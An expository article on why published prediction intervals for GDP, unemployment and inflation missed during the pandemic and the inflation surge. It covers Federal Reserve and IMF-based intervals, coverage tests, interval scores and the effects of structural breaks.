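# Under-coverage of prediction intervals in macroeconomic forecasts during crises

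## What a prediction interval promises and how the promise is checked

A prediction interval is a range that should contain a future value with a stated probability. Central banks and other forecasters publish such intervals around their forecasts of gross domestic product (GDP), unemployment and inflation, so that readers can see how far off the forecasts might be. During the COVID-19 pandemic and the inflation surge that followed, outcomes fell outside many of these intervals far more often than the stated probabilities implied.

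US forecasts from just before the pandemic are a clear example. The Federal Reserve's *Summary of Economic Projections* (2019), published with the minutes of the December meeting, gives a 70 percent interval around the median projection of the policymakers who set US interest rates. The outcomes below come from the July edition of the *Summary of Economic Projections* (2021).

| Fourth quarter of 2020, percent | Median projection | 70 percent interval | Outcome |
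|---|---|---|---|
| Unemployment rate | 3.5 | 2.7 to 4.3 | 6.7 |
| GDP growth over four quarters | 2.0 | 0.4 to 3.6 | −2.4 |
| Consumer price inflation over four quarters | 1.9 | 1.0 to 2.8 | 1.2 |

Unemployment was 3.2 percentage points above the median, four times the 0.8 points that the interval extended on either side. GDP growth missed the median by 4.4 points, with an interval that extended 1.6 points on either side, while inflation fell within its interval. A single miss is weak evidence that an interval was too narrow, since outcomes should fall outside a 70 percent interval about three times in ten. The size of these misses is harder to attribute to chance. If unemployment errors followed a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.8 points, an error of 3.2 points or more in either direction would occur about six times in 100,000.

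The stated probability, 70 percent here, is the interval's nominal coverage. Empirical coverage is the share of outcomes that fell inside the intervals over a series of forecasts. Under-coverage means that this share is further below the nominal coverage than chance explains. The forecast horizon is the time between when a forecast is made and the period it concerns. Intervals usually widen with the horizon. In December 2019, the unemployment interval extended 0.1 percentage points either side of the median for the quarter ending that month, 0.8 points for a year later, 1.5 for two years later and 1.9 for three.

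A fan chart plots these widening intervals around the central path. The Bank of England made the format familiar in the 1990s. Its charts show intervals at several levels, all taken from a density forecast, which is a full probability distribution for the future value. A 90 percent interval usually runs from the 5 percent quantile (the value with a 5 percent chance of a lower outcome) to the 95 percent quantile. The Federal Reserve publishes only 70 percent intervals. It calls them confidence intervals, a term statisticians usually reserve for ranges around an unknown parameter.

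### Where the width comes from

Forecasters get the width of an interval from a fitted model's errors, from the record of past forecasts, or from simulation.

The classic model-based method goes back to the statisticians George Box and Gwilym Jenkins, whose textbook appeared in 1970. Their autoregressive integrated moving average (ARIMA) models predict a series from its own past values and past shocks, and Petropoulos, Apiletti and colleagues (2020), in *Forecasting*, a review of the whole field, still rate them as valuable beside newer methods. The forecaster fits the model, measures the variance of its errors over the same data, works out how those errors accumulate over the horizon, and multiplies the resulting standard deviation by a number from the normal distribution: 1.645 for a 90 percent interval. Take the simplest case, in which each period's deviation from the mean equals φ times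 the previous deviation plus a new shock with standard deviation σ. The forecast error h periods ahead then has variance

σ² × (1 + φ² + φ⁴ + … + φ²⁽ʰ⁻¹⁾).

With σ = 0.5 and φ = 0.9, the 90 percent interval is ±0.8 one period ahead and ±1.4 four periods ahead. These figures hold only if future shocks are normal and as variable as those in the sample, and if the mean and φ do not change. The textbook formula also treats the estimates of φ and σ as exact, and a model's errors on the data it was fitted to tend to be smaller than its errors on new data.

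The Federal Reserve bases its ranges on past forecast errors instead. A note in the February edition of its *Summary of Economic Projections* (2021) defines them as plus or minus the root mean squared error (the square root of the average squared error) of projections for 2000 through 2019 by various private and government forecasters. Under certain assumptions, these ranges have about 70 percent coverage. The figure reflects the normal distribution: if errors are normal and unbiased, 68 percent of them fall within one root mean squared error of zero. A forecaster can avoid assuming normality by ranking the past errors and taking their quantiles, which is also the starting point of conformal prediction. But with only twenty errors, the 5 and 95 percent quantiles depend almost entirely on the largest error in each direction.

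Past forecast errors have an advantage over a model's own residuals because they include the effects of wrong models, bad data and poor judgement. The method assumes that the next error will come from the same distribution as the old ones. The Federal Reserve warns in its chart notes that conditions may differ from the average of the previous 20 years, and it asks its policymakers whether they think so. In December 2019, 13 of 17 judged uncertainty about GDP growth broadly similar to the past. By June 2021, all 18 judged uncertainty about inflation to be higher than in the past, but the interval was calculated from past errors and could not reflect that judgement. That June, the interval for inflation in the following year was ±1.0 points. Four years later, when the 20-year window included the inflation surge, the Federal Reserve's *Summary of Economic Projections* (2025) gave the same interval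 as ±1.7.

The Bank of England's fan charts combine past forecast errors with the judgement of its policymakers. A fan chart is well calibrated when its stated probabilities match observed frequencies. Aikman, Bidder and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Macroeconomic Risks in the UK*, found the inflation fans relatively well calibrated and the GDP fans less so.

Simulating a Bayesian model produces a whole probability density for the forecast. The forecaster starts with a prior distribution for the model's coefficients and error variances and updates it with the data. A computer then draws one set of parameters from the updated distribution and random shocks for each future period, and runs the model forward. It repeats this several thousand times. The 5th and 95th percentiles of the simulated values for each period are the ends of that period's 90 percent interval. In macroeconomics the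 model is often a vector autoregression (VAR), which predicts several series from their own and each other's past values.

Such an interval reflects doubt about the coefficients, which the textbook ARIMA formula leaves out. But every simulated path follows the same equations and draws its shocks from the same family of distributions, so the density can be badly wrong if the economy departs from them. Grob, Daniele and Ziegel (2026), in *Sequentially valid inference for probabilistic inflation forecasts*, built monthly forecasts for the United States, the euro area and Switzerland. The forecasts from their Bayesian VARs tended to be overconfident, with pronounced failures around the global financial crisis in the United States and the post-pandemic surge in the euro area. A plain no-change forecast and simple autoregressions were generally better calibrated.

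### Counting misses, and asking when they come

The obvious way to check 90 percent prediction intervals is to count how many outcomes fall outside them, which should be about 10 percent over many forecasts. Christoffersen (1998), in *Evaluating interval forecasts*, objected that most of the literature went no further than this count and implicitly assumed a constant error variance even where the data clearly contradicted it. Intervals of fixed width can be too wide in calm years and too narrow in turbulent ones, and still contain about 90 percent of outcomes overall.

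*Testing interval forecasts* (Dumitrescu, Hurlin and Madkour, 2011) sets out Christoffersen's conditions using an indicator I, which equals 1 when the outcome misses the interval and 0 when it does not. The intended miss rate is α, which is 0.10 for a 90 percent interval. Unconditional coverage requires that the probability of I = 1 equals α. Independence requires that misses do not cluster. Conditional coverage combines the two by requiring that the probability of a miss in the next period is α whatever the history of earlier hits and misses.

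Suppose that 40 quarterly one-step-ahead intervals at 90 percent produce four misses. Average coverage is exactly right. But if the four misses fall in consecutive quarters in the middle of the sample, three of the four misses are followed by another miss, while only one of the 35 hits before or after them that have a successor is followed by a miss. Christoffersen's independence test compares these two frequencies with a likelihood ratio statistic, which is about 12 here, above the 5 percent critical value of 3.84. The test uses only the previous period. Dumitrescu and colleagues count misses within longer blocks to detect dependence at longer lags.

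When a forecast gives a full density, the probability integral transform (PIT) can be used to check all of it, whereas counting checks only one interval. The PIT is the probability that the forecast assigned to values at or below the outcome. If the forecasts are calibrated, PIT values are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Treating the December 2019 projections as normal distributions, with the half-width of each interval as the standard deviation, gives PIT values of 0.22 for inflation, 0.003 for GDP growth and 0.99997 for unemployment. In a histogram of PIT values, peaks at both ends suggest that the densities are too narrow, a hump in the middle suggests that they are too wide, and a tilt suggests bias. Grob and colleagues warn that opposite biases can cancel, so forecasts that are too low for a stretch and then too high may produce a deceptively flat histogram.

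### Width has a price too

A forecaster can reach any coverage rate by publishing very wide intervals, so a fair comparison has to charge for width. The interval score does this. For an interval from l to u with intended miss rate α and outcome y, it is

(u − l) + (2/α) × (l − y) if y is below l,
(u − l) if y is inside,
(u − l) + (2/α) × (y − u) if y is above u.

A lower score is better. For the unemployment interval of December 2019, α is 0.3 and the width is 1.6 points. The outcome lay 2.4 points above the upper end, so the penalty is (2/0.3) × 2.4 = 16, and adding the width gives a score of 17.6. An interval twice as wide, from 1.9 to 5.1, would have scored 13.9.

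With the multiplier 2/α, forecasters get the best expected score by reporting the interval between the α/2 and 1 − α/2 quantiles of the distribution they actually believe. Lowering the bottom end l by a small amount widens the interval by that amount but reduces the penalty by 2/α times as much whenever the outcome falls below l. The added width and the expected reduction in penalty balance when the chance of an outcome below l is α/2, and the same reasoning applies to the top end. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a score proper when forecasters get the best expected score by reporting their true distribution.

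This also limits what we can conclude from the 2020 miss. The wider interval scores 1.6 points worse in an ordinary year, when unemployment falls inside both intervals, and 3.7 points better in a year like 2020. Its average score would be better over the long run only if such years made up more than three in ten. A 70 percent interval that leaves out rare disasters may be sound, but repeated misses, or misses at the 90 percent level, are much harder to reconcile with the stated probability.

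### How little a short sample reveals

If the forecasts are independent and the intervals are correct, the number of misses follows a binomial distribution. For n forecasts with 90 percent intervals, the standard error of the coverage rate is √(0.9 × 0.1 / n), which is 8.7 percentage points when n = 12.

A perfectly calibrated forecaster who issues 90 percent intervals will miss three or more times in twelve independent forecasts, a coverage rate of 75 percent or less, about 11 percent of the time. The probability of four or more misses is 2.6 percent, so a test at the 5 percent level needs at least four misses to reject correct coverage. If true coverage were 80 percent, that test would detect the shortfall in only about one sample in five. Reducing the standard error of the estimated coverage rate to 2 percentage points takes 225 independent forecasts, or 56 years of quarterly ones. Because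 macroeconomic samples are often small, Wallis (2001) recast the coverage and independence tests as chi-squared tests and considered their exact small-sample distributions, applying them to the US Survey of Professional Forecasters and the Bank of England's fan charts.

Overlapping horizons make estimates of coverage less precise. When a forecaster looks a year ahead every quarter, consecutive forecasts share three of their four quarters of shocks, so one bad quarter can cause four misses in a row. If hits and misses always came in blocks of four, twelve forecasts would hold no more information than three, and the standard error would double to 17 percentage points. Real dependence is usually milder. Misses can also be related across series. The GDP and unemployment misses of 2020 had the same cause, so counting them as two independent failures would overstate the evidence.

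Standard tests assume a sample size fixed beforehand, but analysts tend to test after something has gone wrong, and repeated testing raises the chance of a false alarm. Grob and colleagues avoid this problem by using e-values. An e-value works like the payoff of a one-unit bet that the forecasts are miscalibrated. If they are calibrated, the bet makes no money on average. When forecasting one period ahead, the analyst multiplies the payoffs as they arrive. For calibrated forecasts, the chance that the running product ever reaches 20 is at most 5 percent, however often anyone checks it. Longer horizons need a correction because the forecast periods overlap.

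### Which figure counts as the outcome

All these checks assume the outcome is known, but statistical agencies revise their figures. The version of a series available on a given date is a vintage, and the first official estimate for a period is its first release. Later estimates may add information (news) or remove measurement error (noise). In the July 2021 vintage, US GDP shrank by 2.4 percent over the four quarters of 2020. In the Federal Reserve projections of June 2025, the figure for the same period was −1.0 percent, while unemployment was still 6.7 percent. An interval that started at 0.4 still misses the revised GDP figure, but by half as much, and its interval score drops from 21.9 to 12.5 with no change in the forecast. The same revision could have moved an outcome nearer the edge inside the interval. *Forecasting for monetary policy* (2025) treats revisions as a serious problem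 for evaluating forecasts of GDP growth, but much less so for inflation. A coverage rate for GDP therefore means little unless the evaluator states the vintage.

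## How a shift in the mean or the spread lowers coverage

A prediction interval contains the outcome less often than intended when the forecast errors have a nonzero mean or vary more than the forecaster assumed. A short calculation shows how much each problem lowers coverage.

Suppose a forecaster publishes a central forecast plus and minus zσ. Here σ is the standard deviation that the forecaster assumes for the errors, and z is 1.645 for a 90 percent interval. Divide each error (outcome minus forecast) by σ. The outcome lies inside the interval when this scaled error is between −z and z. If the scaled errors are in fact normal with mean d and standard deviation k, then

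coverage = Φ((z − d)/k) − Φ((−z − d)/k),

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal value is below x. With d = 1 and k = 1, for example, coverage is Φ(0.645) − Φ(−2.645), or 0.740 − 0.004, which is 74 percent.

| Mean error d | Spread k | Coverage, percent | Misses above, percent | Misses below, percent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 90 | 5 | 5 |
| 1 | 1 | 74 | 26 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 36 | 64 | 0 |
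| 0 | 2 | 59 | 21 | 21 |
| 0 | 3 | 42 | 29 | 29 |
| 1 | 2 | 53 | 37 | 9 |

A mean error of half a standard deviation would be hard to notice because coverage is still 86 percent, but coverage falls quickly as the error grows. A wrong mean puts nearly all the misses on one side of the interval, while too small a spread puts them on both, which helps to tell the two faults apart. When k = 2, the interval has to be twice as wide to restore coverage. Doubling the width would also work when d = 2, but a forecaster who knew d could move the centre and keep the old width.

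### Causes that fade with more data, and causes that do not

A structural break is a lasting change in the process that generates the data, and a location shift is a structural break in the mean of a series. Suppose average GDP growth falls by one σ and the forecaster keeps using the old average. Then d is −1 and coverage is 74 percent until the forecaster updates the average. Castle, Clements and Hendry (2016) show in *An Overview of Forecasting Facing Breaks* that this happens even if the forecaster's model was exactly right before the break. They write the outcome as its mean plus the effects of other variables, each measured from its own mean. If only the coefficients on those variables change, the errors still average zero but their variance rises, so d stays at 0 and k goes up.

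Leaving out a relevant variable does little harm to coverage as long as nothing shifts, because the omitted effect averages zero and is already in the residuals used to estimate σ. One exception is a model with positively autocorrelated residuals, whose standard errors can be too small. In *Forecasting from Mis-specified Models in the Presence of Unanticipated Location Shifts*, Clements and Hendry (2010) assume that economic forecasters work with wrong models and mismeasured data, and concentrate on the systematic failures that follow when the mean shifts unexpectedly.

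Larger shocks, such as those of spring 2020, raise k without necessarily changing d. Fat tails make extreme errors more common than under a normal distribution with the same variance, but they need not lower the coverage of a 90 percent interval. If the errors follow a Student t distribution with five degrees of freedom, and the forecaster knows their standard deviation, the usual ±1.645σ interval covers 91 percent of outcomes. A 99 percent interval, however, covers only 98 percent, and errors of four standard deviations or more, like the US unemployment miss of 2020, occur about 360 times in 100,000 instead of 6. Fat tails can therefore explain a huge miss more easily than low coverage at the 90 percent level.

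Ignoring parameter uncertainty lowers coverage only slightly in simple models. If a forecaster estimates a mean and a standard deviation from 10 independent observations and treats both as exact, a nominal 90 percent interval has 85 percent coverage. Coverage is 89 percent with 40 observations and 89.9 percent with 400. It falls further below nominal in models with many coefficients.

Some errors reduce coverage more at longer horizons. In short samples, least squares tends to underestimate persistence, the φ of the simple model in the previous section. If the true φ is 0.9, estimates from 40 observations average about 0.81. A forecaster who uses 0.8 but otherwise knows the process gets 89 percent coverage one period ahead, 83 percent four periods ahead and 77 percent twelve periods ahead.

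A shift in mean growth also lowers coverage more at longer horizons. Suppose quarterly growth has independent errors and its mean moves by half their standard deviation. Over h quarters the shift adds up to h/2 standard deviations, while the standard deviation of the summed errors grows only with the square root of h, so d is √h/2. Coverage is 86 percent for growth over one quarter, 74 percent over four and 36 percent over sixteen.

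More data eliminate the coverage losses from parameter uncertainty and underestimated persistence. The error from assuming a normal distribution remains unless the forecaster switches to quantiles of past errors, which need a long record to be reliable in the tails. More data from before a break do not help with a location shift or larger shocks, and can make coverage worse. Four quarters after a shift, a sample mean that also includes 40 older quarters has moved 9 percent of the way to the new level, compared with 2 percent if it includes 160 older quarters. Data revisions can add to either problem, since a wrong starting value acts like a location shift.

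### US density forecasts before the pandemic

Many density forecasts were already poorly calibrated before 2020. *Evaluating predictive densities of US output growth and inflation* (Rossi and Sekhposyan, 2014) tested normal density forecasts from a range of common models, using data from 1959 to 2010 and re-estimating each model on the latest 40 quarters. Thirty-one of the models used past values of the series being forecast and one additional predictor, such as an interest rate or a measure of the money supply.

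One of their tests in effect checks whether d = 0 and k = 1 in the formula above. It converts each PIT into the matching standard normal value, which for a normal forecast is the scaled error, and checks whether these values have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. One quarter ahead, 29 of the 31 models failed this test for output growth and all 31 failed it for inflation, at the 5 percent level. One year ahead, none failed for output growth and five failed for inflation.

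The better result at the longer horizon may be partly due to how the forecasts were tested. Because year-ahead forecasts overlap, Rossi and Sekhposyan split them into four sets, each with forecasts a year apart, and tested each set against a stricter threshold. This leaves few observations per test and makes failures harder to detect.

For inflation one quarter ahead, all 31 models passed a test for correlation over time in the PITs, but only four passed when the test used squared deviations of the PITs from their average. Large errors tended to cluster, although errors did not come in runs of one sign, and a single σ estimated over ten years cannot follow such changes in the spread.

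An interval can also fail a test because it is too wide. For output growth one quarter ahead, too many outcomes fell near the middle of the densities from a large Bayesian VAR, which suggests that the densities were too wide. An equally weighted average of the single-predictor densities did much better, passing every test for output growth one year ahead. Rossi and Sekhposyan suspect that it did better because it averages across series and models. An averaged density is also wider than its typical member whenever the members have different centres, which partly makes up for members that are too narrow.

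### When four misses in 40 are too many

A single miss in 2020 does not show that a 90 percent interval was miscalibrated, because a calibrated one misses one time in ten. But clustered misses in a series of forecasts can be evidence against the intervals even when average coverage is right, as with the four consecutive misses in 40 quarters in the previous section. If four misses fell at random among 40 quarters, they would all land in the same calendar year only about once in 9,000 times.

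This applies to one-quarter-ahead forecasts. With overlapping year-ahead forecasts, such a cluster would be unremarkable.

Average coverage can also be correct when intervals are too narrow in some quarters and too wide in others. Suppose that k is 3 in one quarter out of ten, so that coverage in those quarters is 42 percent. If the intervals are somewhat too wide the rest of the time and cover 95 percent of outcomes, overall coverage is 90 percent. During a crisis, however, the intervals labeled 90 percent still cover only 42 percent of outcomes.

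The first miss of a crisis deserves more leniency than later ones. Forecasters had little reason to expect lockdowns in December 2019, but they knew about them by the summer of 2020. Castle, Doornik and Hendry (2021) make the same distinction in *The value of robust statistical forecasts in the Covid-19 pandemic*. They argue that unanticipated shifts make large errors fairly common, but that systematic failure comes from not adjusting after the shift.

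An outcome far into the tail of a density forecast is evidence against the forecast, even when the number of misses is not. For example, UK fan charts published in November 2019 gave negligible probabilities to the growth rates that followed in 2020, according to *Covid-19 pandemic and macroeconomic forecasting* (2021).

### Judging forecasts only in extreme periods

Critics of the forecasts look at 2020 because its outcomes were extreme, but even a perfectly calibrated forecast does badly on outcomes selected that way. Suppose that outcomes follow a standard normal distribution and the forecaster knows only the distribution. The interval from −1.645 to 1.645 covers 90 percent of all outcomes but none of the highest 5 percent, which lie above its upper end.

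Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015), in *Forecaster's Dilemma*, show that this kind of selection can make bad forecasts look better than good ones. In their simulation, each outcome is the sum of a predictable part with variance 1/3 and an unpredictable part with variance 2/3. A perfect forecaster knows the predictable part, while an "extremist" adds 2.5 to every perfect forecast. Over 10,000 outcomes, the mean absolute error is 0.64 for the perfect forecaster and 2.51 for the extremist. Among the highest 5 percent of outcomes, the extremist has the lower error, 1.16 against 1.35.

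The effect on intervals is just as strong. In the same set-up, the perfect forecaster's 90 percent intervals cover 90 percent of all outcomes but only about half of the highest 5 percent. The extremist's intervals cover 8 percent of all outcomes but about 65 percent of the highest 5 percent.

Lerch and colleagues found a similar reversal in US data for 1985 to 2011. Over all quarters, an autoregression whose coefficients and shock variance changed over time scored better for GDP growth than one that held both constant. In roughly the tenth of quarters with the weakest growth, the constant model, whose intervals were generally wider, scored better.

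Evaluators can avoid the problem by choosing cases based on what forecasters knew at the time. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) recommends grouping forecasts by their predicted values and averaging the outcomes in each group. For a crisis such as the pandemic, an evaluator could use every forecast issued after it started, up to an end date fixed without looking at the errors. Picking the quarters in which GDP fell most would bring the selection problem back. Comparing several models in those quarters would not remove it, because the extremist beats the perfect forecaster in that kind of comparison.

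### Re-centring after a location shift

After the mean shifts, the latest outcome contains information about the new level. Suppose outcomes now equal a new mean plus independent random errors with variance σ². If a forecaster uses the last outcome as the next forecast, the forecast error is the next period's random error minus the last one. The new mean cancels, which removes the bias, but the variance of the forecast error doubles to 2σ² because two independent errors contribute to it.

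Re-centring the interval on the latest outcome after a shift in the mean doubles the forecast error variance to 2σ², so a 90 percent interval has to widen by a factor of √2, to ±2.33σ. A forecaster who re-centres but keeps the old width gets 76 percent coverage, hardly better than the 74 percent from ignoring a shift of one σ. Re-centring reduces the mean squared error of the central forecast only if the shift is larger than σ, because keeping the old mean gives an error of σ² plus the squared shift. Averaging the last four outcomes reduces the error variance to 1.25σ², but the bias then takes four periods to disappear.

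Re-centring a forecast on the last value adds less error when the series is persistent. If deviations from the mean follow the simple model with φ = 0.9, the last-value forecast has an error variance of 1.05σ², where σ² is now the variance of each new shock. That is only 5 percent above the error variance of the best possible forecast. The method therefore suits unemployment, which moves slowly, better than quarterly GDP growth.

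Re-centring the interval cannot prevent the first miss, and it can cause another if the change was temporary. After a one-quarter collapse in growth, a forecast that repeats the last value implies a second collapse, when the economy may be rebounding. A forecaster cannot tell from a single unusual figure whether it reflects a break or a measurement error, and the two call for opposite corrections. Castle, Doornik and Hendry, in *Forecasting after the start of a break in trend*, wait for a run of one-step errors that have the same sign and grow in size.

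Forecasters can also re-centre a full model. Many macroeconomic models are equilibrium-correction models, whose forecasts return towards an estimated long-run level. After that level shifts, the forecasts still return towards the old one. Hendry (2004), in *Robustifying Forecasts from Equilibrium-Correction Models*, proposed differencing such models, which reduces the bias of their forecasts but increases the variance. One version amounts to adding the model's latest residual to its next forecast. Forecasters have long made such adjustments by hand and call them intercept corrections.

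In their 2016 overview, Castle and colleagues tested intercept correction on UK data. From early 2008 to mid-2011, an autoregression's one-quarter-ahead forecasts of annual GDP growth were too high by 1.1 percentage points on average, with a root mean squared error of 1.65. Intercept correction cut the average error to 0.1 and the root mean squared error to 0.98. For annual unemployment from 2009 to 2014, where they saw no location shift, the correction raised a VAR's root mean squared error from 0.90 to 1.10. The GDP comparison covers only 14 quarters and uses a single later vintage of the data, so it does not show how well the method would have worked in real time.

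### UK unemployment in 2020

The pandemic was an unusual test of these methods because the model wrongly predicted UK unemployment, a series that did not move. Castle and colleagues (2021) fitted the monthly model to data up to December 2019. In it, unemployment depends on its own past, wages, and a rough measure of whether hiring is profitable, which combines output growth, inflation and interest rates. The model passed all their specification tests, and its residuals had a standard deviation of only 0.09 percentage points.

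In April 2020 output was 28 percent lower than a year earlier, and the model predicted a steep rise in unemployment. Measured unemployment barely changed, because the government's furlough scheme paid 80 percent of furloughed workers' wages. The one-month-ahead error was 0.82 points in April and 0.66 in May. April's error was about 9 residual standard deviations, far beyond any value of d in the table above. The location shift was in the relationship between output and unemployment, and so in the forecast errors, while the mean of unemployment had not yet moved.

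They compared this model with Cardt, a forecasting method that averages three simple extrapolations of recent data and damps their trends. Cardt's forecasts do not revert to a long-run level.

| Average absolute error, percentage points | Econometric model | Cardt |
|---|---|---|
| 2019, one month ahead | 0.05 | 0.06 |
| 2019, three months ahead | 0.08 | 0.11 |
| January–September 2020, one month ahead | 0.24 | 0.13 |
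| March–September 2020, three months ahead | 0.81 | 0.37 |

Cardt's one-month-ahead errors in April and May were 0.00 and 0.01. The comparison somewhat favours Cardt because the published unemployment rate is a three-month average, so neighbouring figures share data and the latest one is a good guide to the next. The econometric model also had an advantage, because it used the actual output figures for the month it was forecasting, which no real-time forecaster has.

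Castle and colleagues also adjusted the econometric model directly by adding a constant for the lockdown months of March to May. With only March's data, the estimate of this constant was too imprecise to help much. With one more month of data, the forecasts made in April for the following three months had an average error of 0.18 points, compared with 0.67 without the constant. To make this adjustment, they had to know when the policy began and assume when its effect would end.

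These results concern central forecasts. The paper reports interval coverage for UK COVID-19 cases, where Cardt's 80 percent intervals contained 92 percent of outcomes one day ahead and 80 percent seven days ahead, over 51 partly overlapping forecasts. It remains unclear how well these intervals would cover unemployment after a shift. When unemployment began to rise in the summer, Cardt's central forecasts kept extrapolating the flat months of lockdown. Their three-month-ahead errors for August and September were 0.83 and 0.81 points, while the econometric model's errors had fallen to 0.21 and 0.32.

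## Intervals built from past forecast errors: GDP and inflation in the G7

The Federal Reserve, the European Central Bank and several other central banks set the width of their published intervals from past forecast errors. The method works whether the central forecast comes from judgement or a model. In a crisis, however, the intervals widen too late, because the errors that would justify widening them are known only after outcomes have fallen outside the old intervals.

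### The Federal Reserve's intervals

In *Gauging the Uncertainty of the Economic Outlook Using Historical Forecasting Errors*, Reifschneider and Tulip (2017) explain how the Federal Reserve calculates its 70 percent intervals. For next year's GDP growth, staff collect the projections that up to six forecasters made at the same time of year over the previous 20 years. The six are the policymakers themselves, the Federal Reserve Board's staff, the Congressional Budget Office, the White House and two surveys of mostly private economists. Staff calculate each forecaster's root mean squared error and average the results. They add that average to the policymakers' median projection to get the upper bound and subtract it to get the lower bound.

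The policymakers' own record would be too short because, until late 2007, their projections reached at most a year and a half ahead. Other forecasters' errors are a reasonable substitute because forecasters tend to make the same mistakes at the same time. The correlations between their errors typically range from 0.85 to 0.98. Errors from six forecasters therefore provide little more information than errors from one.

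Reifschneider and Tulip checked the 70 percent figure against errors from 1996 to 2015. At almost all horizons, the share of errors within one root mean squared error of zero did not differ significantly from the 68 percent that a normal distribution implies. But they had calculated the width from the same errors, so this tests the shape of the distribution more than whether past errors are a good guide to future ones. Of the policymakers' own projections since late 2007, 72 percent fell within the range for GDP growth, 78 percent for unemployment and 75 percent for inflation, though few of these observations were independent.

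The width also depends on which crises fall within the 20 years. For GDP growth and unemployment, root mean squared errors were much larger over 1996–2015 than over 1988–2007, because the later window includes the whole global financial crisis. Reifschneider and Tulip point out that using this window amounts to assuming one such crisis every 20 years.

Two of the three intervals for 2020 in the December 2019 projections did not contain the actual outcome. The Federal Reserve's *Part 3* (2020), a chapter of its February report to Congress, also gives medians and error ranges for the next two years.

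| Percent | 70 percent interval for 2021 | Outcome | 70 percent interval for 2022 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP growth over four quarters | −0.1 to 3.9 | 5.4 | −0.2 to 3.8 | about 1 |
| Unemployment rate, fourth quarter | 2.1 to 5.1 | 4.2 | 1.8 to 5.6 | 3.6 |
| Consumer price inflation over four quarters | 1.0 to 3.0 | between 5 and 6 | 1.1 to 2.9 | between 5 and 6 |

The 2021 GDP figure is from the Federal Reserve's September 2024 projections (2024). Over the three years, five of nine intervals missed, so empirical coverage was 44 percent. The count alone is weak evidence of under-coverage, because even nine independent 70 percent intervals would produce five or more misses about one time in ten, and these nine came from a single forecast date. The size of the inflation misses is stronger evidence, because inflation was three to four points above the median in both years, while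 the intervals extended only about one point from it.

Policymakers could revise the centre of the interval much faster than a 20-year window could change its width. By September 2020, their median projection for growth over 2020 was −3.7 percent, according to chart data from the Federal Reserve (2020). That projection missed the estimate of −2.4 percent published in March 2021 by 1.3 percentage points, while the December 2019 projection missed it by 4.4 points.

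The intervals are also symmetric by construction. In December 2019 a small majority of policymakers thought growth was more likely to fall short of their projections than to exceed them, but the published interval extended equally far in both directions.

### Ranking the errors of IMF forecasts

A forecaster can rank past errors instead of squaring them. Reifschneider and Tulip note that the Reserve Bank of Australia does this, but they prefer root mean squared errors, partly because these vary less from sample to sample.

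*Simple Macroeconomic Forecast Distributions for the G7 Economies* (Becker, Krüger and Schienle, 2025) tests a ranking method on International Monetary Fund (IMF) forecasts for Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States. The IMF publishes forecasts of annual GDP growth and inflation each spring and autumn. The paper uses those for the current and next year, which gives four horizons. It compares them with the figure the IMF published in the autumn after the year being forecast.

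For each country, variable and horizon, they rank the absolute errors of the latest 11 years. The ninth smallest is the half-width of the 80 percent interval, and the sixth smallest is the half-width of the 50 percent interval. If an interval is wider at a shorter horizon than at a longer one, they average the two. They chose these settings using only data up to 2012 and kept 2013–2023 as a hold-out period.

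The 80 percent interval is slightly too narrow even in stable times. If the errors are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely, the next absolute error has the same chance of taking any of the 12 places among the 11 old ones. It therefore has a 9/12, or 75 percent, chance of being no larger than the ninth smallest. Using the tenth smallest would give 83 percent. In the 2001–2012 data, the 80 percent intervals covered 73 to 76 percent of GDP outcomes at the three shorter horizons and 64 percent at the longest. For inflation, they covered 67 to 76 percent.

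Becker and colleagues also tried keeping the signs of the errors, which lets an interval extend further on one side. These intervals contained only 54 to 70 percent of outcomes in 2001–2012. The same counting argument explains much of the difference. A signed 80 percent interval runs from the second to the tenth of the 11 ranked errors, so the chance that it contains the outcome is 8/12, or 67 percent.

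### Coverage from 2013 to 2023

The IMF-based intervals were compared with three benchmarks. Two also take their width from past forecast errors, one using those of a simple autoregression and the other those of a Bayesian VAR for GDP growth and inflation. The third uses the density the Bayesian VAR itself produces. The VAR's shock variance is constant because a version with changing volatility ran into problems for some countries, including France and the United Kingdom, after the 2020 GDP figures.

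Coverage was close to nominal for all four methods over the whole hold-out period, but mostly far lower in 2020–2023. The table gives the percentage of outcomes inside the 80 percent intervals.

| Variable and forecast | IMF, past errors | Autoregression, past errors | Bayesian VAR, past errors | Bayesian VAR, own density |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP, same year, autumn | 44 | 76 | 76 | 32 |
| GDP, same year, spring | 56 | 64 | 64 | 68 |
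| GDP, next year, autumn | 36 | 64 | 60 | 60 |
| GDP, next year, spring | 40 | 44 | 44 | 44 |
| Inflation, same year, autumn | 64 | 60 | 60 | 56 |
| Inflation, same year, spring | 40 | 48 | 56 | 84 |
| Inflation, next year, autumn | 36 | 48 | 60 | 76 |
| Inflation, next year, spring | 24 | 64 | 52 | 80 |

Averaged over the four horizons, every method's intervals covered less than 80 percent of outcomes for both variables. At individual horizons, coverage reached the nominal rate only for inflation, where intervals from the VAR's own density did so for both spring forecasts.

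Each entry in the table summarises 25 outcomes, because Japan drops out after 2020 for lack of benchmark data. If the outcomes were independent, the standard error would be 8 percentage points. The true uncertainty is larger because the countries went through the same pandemic and inflation surge within four years. Becker and colleagues call the results for this period illustrative, because singling out extreme years risks the selection problem that Lerch and colleagues described.

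The paper gives no separate coverage rate for 2013–2019, but a range can be calculated. At each horizon, 49 of the 74 outcomes date from before 2020. The IMF-based GDP intervals covered 44 percent of the other 25 on average. If they covered 75 to 80 percent of all 74, they must have covered 91 to 98 percent of those from before 2020. In that case the intervals were too wide in the calm years, when many still drew on errors from the financial crisis, and too narrow afterwards.

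### Why the IMF-based intervals did better for GDP than for inflation

In 2020–2023 the IMF-based intervals had better interval scores than all three benchmarks for GDP at three of the four horizons. For inflation they had worse scores at three of the four.

The IMF-based intervals for GDP missed more often than most of the benchmarks but could still score better, because the interval score also depends on the width of the intervals and the distance of each miss. The IMF's central forecasts probably helped, since its economists knew about the lockdowns in April 2020, while the models had data only up to the first quarter. For forecasts made in spring for the same year, the average score of the 80 percent intervals was 6.5 for the IMF-based method and between 9.8 and 12.0 for the benchmarks.

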